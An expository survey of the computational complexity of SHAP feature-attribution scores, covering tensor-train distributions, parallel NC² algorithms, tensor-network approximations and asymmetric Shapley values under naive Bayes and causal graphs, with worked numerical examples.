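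Under a Markov chain, both interventional and conditional scores are tractable for trees and linear models, so the choice between them can depend only on the purpose of the explanation. Under naive Bayes, datasets and hidden Markov models, only the interventional scores can be computed exactly and quickly. They do not approximate the conditional scores, because with two identical features the two kinds of score differ by half of the total attribution.

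Someone who needs conditional scores can estimate them instead of computing them exactly. If the hidden Markov model is known, one pass per leaf gives the conditional value of a decision tree for any single coalition. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 74,000 random coalitions are enough to estimate one score to within 0.01 with 95% probability, for a tree with outputs between 0 and 1. This is much slower than computing the interventional score exactly, but it estimates the conditional score.

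*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also mentions a compromise that keeps the interventional average but restricts it to merged inputs that lie where data occur. This average divides by the share of draws that qualify, which depends on the coalition. In the four-row dataset, all four rows qualify for the empty coalition, three for {1} and two for {1, 2}. The compromise therefore brings back a denominator that varies with S, and the 2025 theorem does not cover it. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk and colleagues keep the ordinary interventional value and enlarge the family of distributions instead.

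## 2025: tensor-train distributions and parallel computation

Interventional SHAP is tractable under a hidden Markov model because each probability can be computed as a product of small matrices. The proof doesn't require the entries of these matrices to be probabilities. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk and colleagues allow any distribution that such a product can represent, even if the matrices have negative entries. They also prove that many processors running in parallel can compute the SHAP scores in a number of steps that grows much more slowly than the number of features.

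### A probability table as a chain of small arrays

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index and a matrix has two. The probabilities of all inputs with 30 binary features form a tensor with 30 indices and 1,073,741,824 entries. A tensor network replaces this large tensor with several small arrays, some of which share an index. Contraction recovers an entry of the large tensor by multiplying the matching entries of the small arrays and summing over all values of the shared indices. Matrix multiplication is a simple case, which sums over the one index that two matrices share.

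In a tensor train, the small arrays stand in a line, one per feature, and each shares an index with the next. These arrays are the cores of the train. Core j holds one matrix for each value of feature j, and

$$P(x)=G^{(1)}_{x_1}\,G^{(2)}_{x_2}\cdots G^{(n)}_{x_n}.$$

The first core holds row vectors and the last holds column vectors, so the product is a single number. The size r of the matrices is called the bond dimension. With 30 binary features and r = 2, the cores hold 232 numbers in total.

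A hidden Markov model takes this form as soon as one multiplies each transition matrix by the emission probabilities of the feature that follows it. Glasser, Sweke and colleagues (2019), in *Expressive power of tensor-network factorizations for probabilistic modeling*, give this conversion. Take the machine from the previous section, which is faulty or sound, and three readings of its sensor. The cores are

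| Reading | Core for value 0 | Core for value 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | (1/8, 3/8) | (3/8, 1/8) |
| X₂ | rows (3/16, 3/16) and (1/16, 9/16) | rows (9/16, 1/16) and (3/16, 3/16) |
| X₃ | column (3/8, 5/8) | column (5/8, 3/8) |

The first core includes the starting probabilities of 1/2, and the last one sums over the final condition of the machine. Three readings of 1 have the probability

$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac38&\tfrac18\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac9{16}&\tfrac1{16}\\[2pt]\tfrac3{16}&\tfrac3{16}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac58\\[2pt]\tfrac38\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac{15}{64}&\tfrac3{64}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac58\\[2pt]\tfrac38\end{pmatrix}=\tfrac{21}{128}.$$

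The conversion also works in the other direction. A train with bond dimension r and no negative entries becomes a hidden Markov model with at most r² states. Non-negative trains and hidden Markov models can therefore represent the same distributions with models of similar size.

### What the bond dimension limits

If the chain is cut between two features, the probabilities can be written as a matrix with one row for each combination of values before the cut and one column for each combination after it. Every entry is a row vector of length r times a column vector of length r, so the rank of this matrix is at most r. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) gives the bound for networks of any shape, where the rank is at most the product of the dimensions of all the bonds that are cut. These bonds carry all dependence between the two sides, so the features are independent when r = 1.

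Suppose six fair coins form identical pairs, with X₁ = X₄, X₂ = X₅ and X₃ = X₆. In the order X₁, …, X₆, the bond after X₃ has to carry the values of three coins, so the matrix for that cut has rank 8. In the order X₁, X₄, X₂, X₅, X₃, X₆, each bond carries at most one coin, and r = 2 is enough. For 30 coins in 15 pairs, the bond dimension is 32,768 in the first kind of order and 2 in the second. The bond dimension can also grow when a table is converted to a train from another shape. Heidari and Rabusseau show that a table stored compactly as a ring of arrays with bond dimension χ generally needs a train whose bond dimension grows like χ², because a cut through the train cuts the ring in two places.

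Negative entries can make a train smaller. Let two features take four values each, and let the eight pairs marked 1 be equally likely:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Rows 1 and 4 have the same sum as rows 2 and 3, so the rank is 3 and a train with r = 3 can represent the distribution. A hidden Markov model needs four states, because the (row, column) pairs (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 3) must each come from a different state. A state that could produce two of them could also produce a pair that never occurs.

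Born machines, which come from quantum physics, define a probability as the squared absolute value of a tensor train's output. Squaring a train with bond dimension r gives another train with bond dimension at most r². Glasser and colleagues prove that neither Born machines nor hidden Markov models always need fewer parameters than the other. The tensor-train theorem extends the hidden Markov case to Born machines and trains with negative entries.

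### Two tables behind every score

Splitting each difference in the Shapley formula into its two terms gives a single sum over all coalitions,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N}w_i(S)\,v(S),\qquad w_i(S)=\pm\frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!},$$

where k is the number of members of S other than i. The sign is plus if S contains i and minus if it does not. The weights and the coalition values are both tensors with one two-valued index per feature, which records whether the feature is known or missing. Marzouk and colleagues compute interventional scores from these tensors in three steps:

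1. They write the weights as a tensor train. Its bond carries k, which goes up by 1 at every known feature other than i, and the sign depends on whether feature i is known. The bond also carries i, so that one train serves all n scores. This makes the bond dimension n², or 900 for 30 features.
2. They build the table of coalition values from the model's network, the distribution's network and one small array per feature, which they call a router. The router receives the explained value, a value drawn from the distribution, and the known-or-missing index. It passes the explained value to the model if the feature is known and the drawn value if it is missing.
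3. They contract the two tables over the known-or-missing indices, which leaves the scores.

The published formulas need two corrections. The weights use the size of S where they should use k, so the full coalition gets the undefined factor (−1)!. The code that means "known" in the weights means "missing" in the routers, which would reverse the sign of every score. Neither correction makes the arrays larger, so the theorems still hold.

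### One coalition by hand

Suppose the model outputs 1, raising an alarm, if at least two of the three sensor readings are 1. This model is also a tensor train with bond dimension 2. After the first reading, the bond records whether that reading was 1. After the second, it records whether one or both readings were 1. It needs no third state for the case where neither was, because the output is then 0 whatever the third reading is.

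For the input (1, 1, 1) and the coalition {1}, the calculation goes along the chain with a pair of numbers (faulty, sound) for each possible count of 1s.

| After reading | One 1 so far | Two 1s so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (known) | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0) |
| 2 (missing) | (1/8, 3/8) | (3/8, 1/8) |

At the first reading, the router sends a 1 to the model whatever the sensor shows, so the two vectors in the distribution's first core add up to (1/2, 1/2). The second reading is missing. If it is 0, the count stays the same, and multiplying by the matrix for 0 gives (1/8, 3/8). If it is 1, the count rises, and the matrix for 1 gives (3/8, 1/8).

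At the third reading, the branch with one 1 needs another 1 and contributes (1/8)(5/8) + (3/8)(3/8) = 7/32. The branch with two 1s accepts either value and contributes 1/2. The coalition's value is therefore v({1}) = 23/32. The conditional value would be higher, at 49/64, because observing a 1 makes a fault more likely.

The other values are v(∅) = 1/2, v({2}) = 47/64 and v({3}) = 23/32, and v is 1 for every larger coalition. For feature 1, the signed values add up to 7/32 for k = 0, 35/64 for k = 1 and 0 for k = 2. Multiplying these sums by the weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 and adding the results gives a score of 21/128. Feature 3 has the same score, feature 2 has 22/128, and the three scores add up to 1/2.

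### Fewer steps with more processors

If the model and the distribution are both tensor trains, the router and the three cores at each position combine into one square matrix of size D = n² · d_M · d_P, where d_M and d_P are the bond dimensions of the model and the distribution. The Shapley scores come from a product of n such matrices, which takes polynomial time to compute.

The order in which one multiplies neighbouring matrices does not matter, so many processors can share the work. They can turn 30 matrices into 15 by multiplying them in pairs, then into 8, 4, 2 and 1, which takes five rounds instead of 29 multiplications in a row. Within a round, they compute all products of entries at once and then add up D numbers in pairs, which takes about log₂ D steps. The total number of steps grows like

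$$\log n\,\bigl(\log n+\log d_M+\log d_P\bigr).$$

Marzouk and colleagues prove that interventional SHAP for tensor trains is in NC², the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve in a number of steps bounded by the square of the logarithm of the input size. The larger class NC allows any fixed power of the logarithm. Most researchers believe that some polynomial-time problems are outside NC, so the result is stronger than a polynomial-time algorithm. The paper bounds the number of processors by n⁵ times the two bond dimensions. This seems too low, since multiplying two D × D matrices the ordinary way takes D³ products of entries, but the number is polynomial either way.

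The number of processors can still be impractically large. For a tree with 1,024 leaves, 30 features and a two-state hidden Markov model, computing one feature's score by handling each leaf separately uses matrices of size 30 × 2 = 60. The first round needs about 3.3 billion processors, and the whole calculation takes roughly 50 steps. The sequential calculation from the previous section gives all 30 scores with about 18 million multiplications. The paper is purely theoretical and reports no running times.

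### Trees, linear models and recurrent networks

The result covers other models because they convert into trains:

| Model | Bond dimension | What the bond carries |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with L leaves of output 1 | L | Which of these leaves the input can still reach |
| Linear model | 2 | The sum so far and a constant 1 |
| Linear recurrent network with d hidden units | d + 1 | The hidden units and a constant 1 |

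A linear recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its hidden units by a linear rule that may depend on the symbol. For a tree ensemble that predicts a number, adding up the trees' scores takes only a logarithmic number of extra steps. The same paper also converts narrow binarized neural networks into tensor trains.

For trees, the proof assumes that the input is already a list of the tree's paths. Converting a tree to this list takes polynomial time, and the list can be stored for reuse, but the paper does not prove that the conversion is in NC. The assumption is probably harmless, since finding the path to each leaf is a routine parallel task.

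The theorem allows the feature distribution to be independent features, a dataset, a Markov chain, a hidden Markov model or a Born machine. For the first four, the earlier 2025 paper had already given polynomial-time algorithms for every predictor the theorem covers, because a linear recurrent network is equivalent to a weighted automaton. The theorem's advance for those four distributions is the parallel bound, which matters little for linear models because their interventional score depends only on the mean of each feature.

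Conditional SHAP remains hard because tensor-train distributions include hidden Markov models. The Shapley weights do not depend on the value function, so a small tensor train for the conditional coalition values would be enough to compute the scores. The 2024 construction for Markov chains amounts to building such a train.

### Networks that are not chains

Marzouk and colleagues prove that interventional SHAP is #P-hard for tensor networks of arbitrary shape. They start from a logical formula that joins K clauses with "and", each of which joins conditions with "or". A tensor train with bond dimension 2 can check one clause. Stacking K such trains and adding arrays that copy each feature's value to every row gives a grid that computes the whole formula. The grid has few entries, but merging its rows into one train can require a bond dimension of 2ᴷ, which is over a billion for 30 clauses.

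The proof uses independent fair coins as the distribution, so the difficulty comes from the model. The distribution can also make the problem hard. A Bayesian network can be converted into a tensor network, and with such a network as the distribution, the interventional score of a model that returns X₁ requires the probability that X₁ = 1, which is #P-hard to compute in general. Marzouk and colleagues leave tree-shaped networks, which lie between chains and arbitrary graphs, to future work.

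*Interaction Tensor SHAP* (Hasegawa and Okada, 2025) extends both the NC² result and the hardness result to interactions, which measure how much the effect of one feature depends on another. The interaction of features i and j involves the difference v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T), and taking this difference changes only two cores of the train. Hasegawa and Okada warn that the bond dimension of a general table may grow exponentially with the number of features, so finding a usable train can become the bottleneck.

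### Fitting a small network to a large model

Most neural networks have no known small train. In *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2025) fit a train that approximates the model, then compute exact scores for the fitted train. They evaluate it at n settings of a number t and solve linear equations for the totals of each coalition size, much like the 2020 method for independent features. If the fitted train matches all the model's coalition values to within ε, each Shapley value is within 2ε of the original model's. On public datasets, their method ran 25 to 1,000 times faster than KernelSHAP-IQ, an estimation method for interactions, at comparable accuracy. Fitting also takes time, which they spread over groups of similar inputs.

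Heidari and Rabusseau instead fit a network directly to the coalition values, for models that make predictions about molecules. The network has one array per atom and the same shape as the molecule, so rings don't have to be represented inefficiently as chains. With as few as 50 evaluations of the model, the scores reached a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact ones. In these experiments, missing atoms' features are set to their average values, so the scores are baseline SHAP and involve no dependence between features. The method accepts coalition values from any value function, including conditional ones, but those values must first be computed or estimated.

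## 2026: restricting the feature order makes naive Bayes tractable

The tensor-train results cover many distributions, but only for interventional SHAP. Averaging over fewer feature orders, while keeping the same value function, can make conditional SHAP easier to compute. The ordinary Shapley value includes orders that reveal an effect before its cause. In *Beyond Shapley*, Ezequiel Companeetz, Santiago Cifuentes and Sergio Abriola prove that leaving out those orders makes naive Bayes distributions as easy to handle as independent features.

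### Revealing causes before effects

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, proposed scores of this kind to bring causal knowledge into explanations. The user supplies a causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects and no cycles. Let T be the set of orders in which every cause comes before its effects, and let S_π be the set of features that come before feature i in the order π. The asymmetric Shapley value is

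$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{\pi\in T}\bigl(v(S_\pi\cup\{i\})-v(S_\pi)\bigr).$$

Frye and colleagues use the conditional value function for v. If the graph has no arrows, T contains all orders and the formula gives ordinary conditional SHAP. With arrows, the scores still add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, because the changes along each order do. But they lose symmetry, the rule that two features with the same effect on every coalition get the same score. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the game-theory idea of averaging over allowed orders to Faigle and Kern in 1992.

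For the two identical features, a graph with the arrow X₁ → X₂ allows only the order in which X₁ comes first. X₁ then raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, and X₂ adds nothing. The scores are 1/2 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, whereas conditional SHAP gives 1/4 to each.

The weight of a coalition now depends on which features it contains, not just its size. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) gives an example with four features, G, D, C₁ and C₂. The only arrow is G → D, which allows 12 of the 24 orders. In the score of C₁, the coalition {G} has weight 1/6, {C₂} has 1/12, and {D} has 0 because D cannot come before G. The ordinary formula gives each of them 1/12.

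Asymmetric scores can be computed from a very incomplete causal graph. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They required only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features. Sex had a small ordinary score but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. The *shapr* package can compute asymmetric scores for such partial orderings, in which groups of features follow one another.

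At the other extreme, the user can fix the whole order. Frye and colleagues did this for brain recordings with 178 time steps. With a single order, the score of step k is v({1, …, k}) − v({1, …, k − 1}), so all the scores together need only 179 coalition values. Ordinary conditional SHAP is #P-hard under a hidden Markov model, but with a fixed order the scores for a weighted automaton are still tractable, because one pass along the sequence computes each coalition value. The readings in a hidden Markov model do not cause one another, so the time order is the user's choice and not a requirement of the causal graph.

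### The theorem for naive Bayes

Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola take the naive Bayes network itself as the causal graph, so the parent X₀ comes before all its children. They prove that, for any family of models, computing asymmetric scores under naive Bayes distributions takes polynomial time exactly when computing ordinary SHAP scores under independent features does.

To see why, suppose there are n children. The graph allows n! orders, all of which start with X₀. By the time any child joins, X₀ is known, and the children are independent given its value. Let P′ be the distribution in which X₀ always has its observed value and each child has its probabilities given that value. All features are independent under P′, and

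$$v(\{X_0\}\cup S)=v'(S),$$

where v′ is the value function under P′. X₀ cannot change anything under P′, so its place in the order does not matter, and each child's asymmetric score equals its ordinary SHAP score under P′.

The parent's score is v({X₀}) − v(∅). The value v({X₀}) is the model's average output under P′, and v(∅) is a weighted sum of two such averages, one for each value of X₀. By the 2020 theorem for independent features, any method that computes SHAP scores in polynomial time can also be used to compute these averages in polynomial time.

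The table compares the scores of two models at the input (1, 1, 1). It uses the earlier example, in which the two children equal 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9 if the parent is 1.

| Model | Kind of score | X₀ | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns X₀ | Conditional SHAP | 157/504 | 37/504 | 58/504 |
| Returns X₀ | Asymmetric | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if X₁ = X₂ = 1 | Conditional SHAP | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
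| 1 if X₁ = X₂ = 1 | Asymmetric | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

For the model that returns X₀, the parent's score is 1 − 1/2, without the sum of logistic functions that made the ordinary score hard to compute. For the other model, learning that X₀ = 1 raises the expected output from 0.42 to 0.72. The remaining 0.28 goes to the children, which are then two independent features with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9.

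The converse holds because independent features are a special case of naive Bayes in which the parent has no influence on the other features, so any feature can serve as the parent. Picking the parent and then the order of the rest at random gives a uniformly random order of all the features, so the ordinary SHAP score is the average of the asymmetric scores over all choices of parent. For the model that outputs 1 if three fair coins all show 1, the first coin's score is 1/8 when it is the parent and 3/8 when either of the others is. The average is 7/24, the score found earlier under independence.

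Asymmetric scores under naive Bayes can therefore be computed exactly in polynomial time for decision trees, tree ensembles that predict a number, and linear models. Computing them remains #P-hard for logistic regression, whose average output is hard to compute even when the features are independent.

### Why the denominators cancel

In an allowed order, the features revealed so far always include all of their own causes. For such a coalition, a Bayesian network gives the probability of the known values directly as

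$$P(x_S)=\prod_{j\in S}P\bigl(x_j\mid x_{\text{parents of }j}\bigr).$$

The denominator has one factor per known feature, as it does under independence. The coalitions that make exact computation hard under naive Bayes contain children but not the parent, and no allowed order produces them.

Tractability depends on revealing causes before effects. Frye and colleagues also describe a *proximate* version, which reveals effects first to favour immediate causes. Under naive Bayes, this version puts the parent last and leaves the children in any order. If we add a child that is an exact copy of X₀ and the model returns X₀, the copy's score is the same sum over subsets of the other children that makes conditional SHAP NP-hard.

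The parent also has to be one of the features. If it is unobserved, as in Marzouk and colleagues' definition of naive Bayes, no feature causes another, so all orders are allowed and the asymmetric score is ordinary conditional SHAP. A classifier that predicts a disease from its symptoms is an example, because the disease is the parent and is not an input to the model.

### Grouping the orders of a tree

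For other causal graphs, Companeetz and colleagues group the allowed orders by the set of features that come before the scored feature. Adding the scored feature changes v by the same amount in every order in a group, so the algorithm computes only two coalition values and the number of orders for each group.

They work this out for rooted trees, in which every feature except the root has exactly one parent. Suppose a root R has the children X and A, and A has the children B and C. The graph allows eight orders, and those for X fall into five groups:

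| Features before X | Orders | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 1/4 |
| R, A | 2 | 1/4 |
| R, A, B | 1 | 1/8 |
| R, A, C | 1 | 1/8 |
| R, A, B, C | 2 | 1/4 |

The ancestors of X always come before it and its descendants always come after it, so only the unrelated features can fall on either side. A branch that is a single leaf has 2 possibilities, because its feature either comes before X or doesn't. In a larger branch, either no feature comes before X, or the top feature does, together with any combination from the branches below it. The number of possibilities is therefore 1 plus the product of the lower branches' counts. For example, the branch with A at the top has 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 possibilities. The number of groups is the product of the counts for all the unrelated branches.

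Companeetz and colleagues prove that a tree with l leaves has at most hˡ + 1 groups, where the depth h is the number of features from the root to the deepest leaf. They conclude that shallow trees have few groups, but the exponent in the bound is the number of leaves, so the bound can be large even for a shallow tree. As a test of their conclusion, the table lists the number of groups for a feature at the end of a branch in each of four trees with 31 features.

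| Causal graph | Depth | Leaves | Groups | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 31 | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| Three chains of ten below a root | 11 | 3 | 121 | 1,332 |
| Balanced binary tree | 5 | 16 | 176,020 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Naive Bayes | 2 | 30 | 536,870,912 | 1.1 × 10⁹ |

In these examples, shallower trees have more groups. With n children, a naive Bayes leaf has 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible preceding sets, since any subset of the other children can come before it. Grouping does not shorten the ordinary formula's sum over the other children, and only the theorem makes the scores tractable. The number of groups stays small when the tree has few leaves.

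For decision trees, the argument behind the theorem extends to every rooted tree that serves as both network and causal graph, although Companeetz and colleagues do not state this. Once the coalition is known, the unknown features form independent branches below the known ones. The probability that an input follows a given path through the decision tree is therefore a product with one factor per known feature and one per unknown branch. The number of orders in a group splits up in the same way, provided one tracks how many features of each branch come before X.

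A program can therefore work up from the leaves of the causal graph, storing for each branch and each number k one total over all the ways to reveal k of the branch's features before X. In the naive Bayes case with 30 children, it handles 30 totals for each path instead of 536,870,912 groups. Adding the results for all the model's paths gives the score in polynomial time, however many leaves the causal graph has.

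### Sampling orders

If the graph is not a tree, or the model's conditional values do not factor, one can still estimate the score by drawing allowed orders at random and averaging the changes in v. Companeetz and colleagues prove that small errors in the sampling distribution and in the values of v cause only a proportionally small error in the score.

The orders have to be equally likely, but choosing the next feature with equal probability from those available does not make them so. In the five-feature example, two of the eight orders reveal X immediately after R and six reveal A. Picking either with probability 1/2 would put X next twice as often as it should. The correct method weights each candidate by the number of orders that continue with it. Counting these orders is intractable for general graphs, but Companeetz and colleagues give an exact algorithm for polytrees, which are graphs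 with no cycles even if the direction of the arrows is ignored. For other graphs they use a random walk over orders. Lee and colleagues also use a random walk, which swaps neighbouring features and lets users give some features higher priority.

Companeetz and colleagues tested their methods on two published Bayesian networks, Cancer and Child, using decision trees trained on data drawn from the networks. They removed some arrows from Child to make it a polytree. The modified network allowed 7.41 × 10¹¹ feature orders, which fell into an average of about 2,003 groups per feature. A desktop computer found all the groups in less than a second. The number of orders is a weak baseline, because the ordinary Shapley formula also groups orders by preceding set.

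Drawing 1,000 orders for Child took 1.1 seconds and 30,000 took 10.8 seconds. Scores based on 1,000 orders had an average relative error of about 8%, with the largest relative errors on scores close to zero. This is more accurate than Hoeffding's inequality suggests, since for a model with outputs between 0 and 1 it only guarantees an absolute error below 0.086 with 95% probability from 1,000 orders.

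### When the network is not a causal graph

The theorem requires the same graph to describe both the probabilities and the causes. Several networks can describe the same distribution, however, and the scores depend on which one the user draws. The example with two children is also the distribution of the network X₁ → X₀ → X₂, and of X₂ → X₀ → X₁. For the model that returns X₀, the three graphs give different scores:

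| Causal graph | X₀ | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₀ → X₁ and X₀ → X₂ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ → X₀ → X₂ | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| X₂ → X₀ → X₁ | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

Data from this distribution cannot show which row is right. Companeetz and colleagues acknowledge that a network's arrows need not be causal. They consider the double use justified only if the network reflects the real causal structure, and otherwise call it a modelling simplification. Frye and colleagues advise users to have a domain expert check any causal information, because a wrong arrow would cancel the method's benefit.

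### A different question

Even with the right graph, an asymmetric score measures something different from conditional SHAP. It measures what a feature adds once its causes are known, so causes receive the credit for information they share with their effects. In the model that outputs 1 if both children are 1, the parent has the highest asymmetric score even though the model doesn't use it.

Companeetz and colleagues defend this as the purpose of the score. When one feature is a function of another, ordinary SHAP can give both the same credit, but they argue that the feature the other depends on is intuitively more relevant. Frye and colleagues designed the score to give better explanations, and Companeetz and colleagues treat faster computation as a possible extra benefit.

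The scores do not always favour causes, however. In *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) examine models in which features interact. Suppose the output is X₁ · X₂, where the features are independent with mean zero and X₁ comes first. Knowing X₁ alone leaves the expected output at zero, so X₂ gets all the credit even though the two play the same role. For (2X₁ + 2X₂)² with standard normal features, X₂ explains three times as much of the variance as X₁. Kelen and colleagues conclude that the method does not always find root causes reliably, and suggest using it with models that sum a separate function of each feature.

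Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, raise a problem with features that are effects of Y, the quantity the model predicts. If X influences Y through another feature M, X comes first in the feature order and gets credit for everything it reveals about Y. If instead Y influences M and M influences X, M comes first and X scores zero because it adds nothing once M is known, even though X alone may predict Y equally well in both cases.
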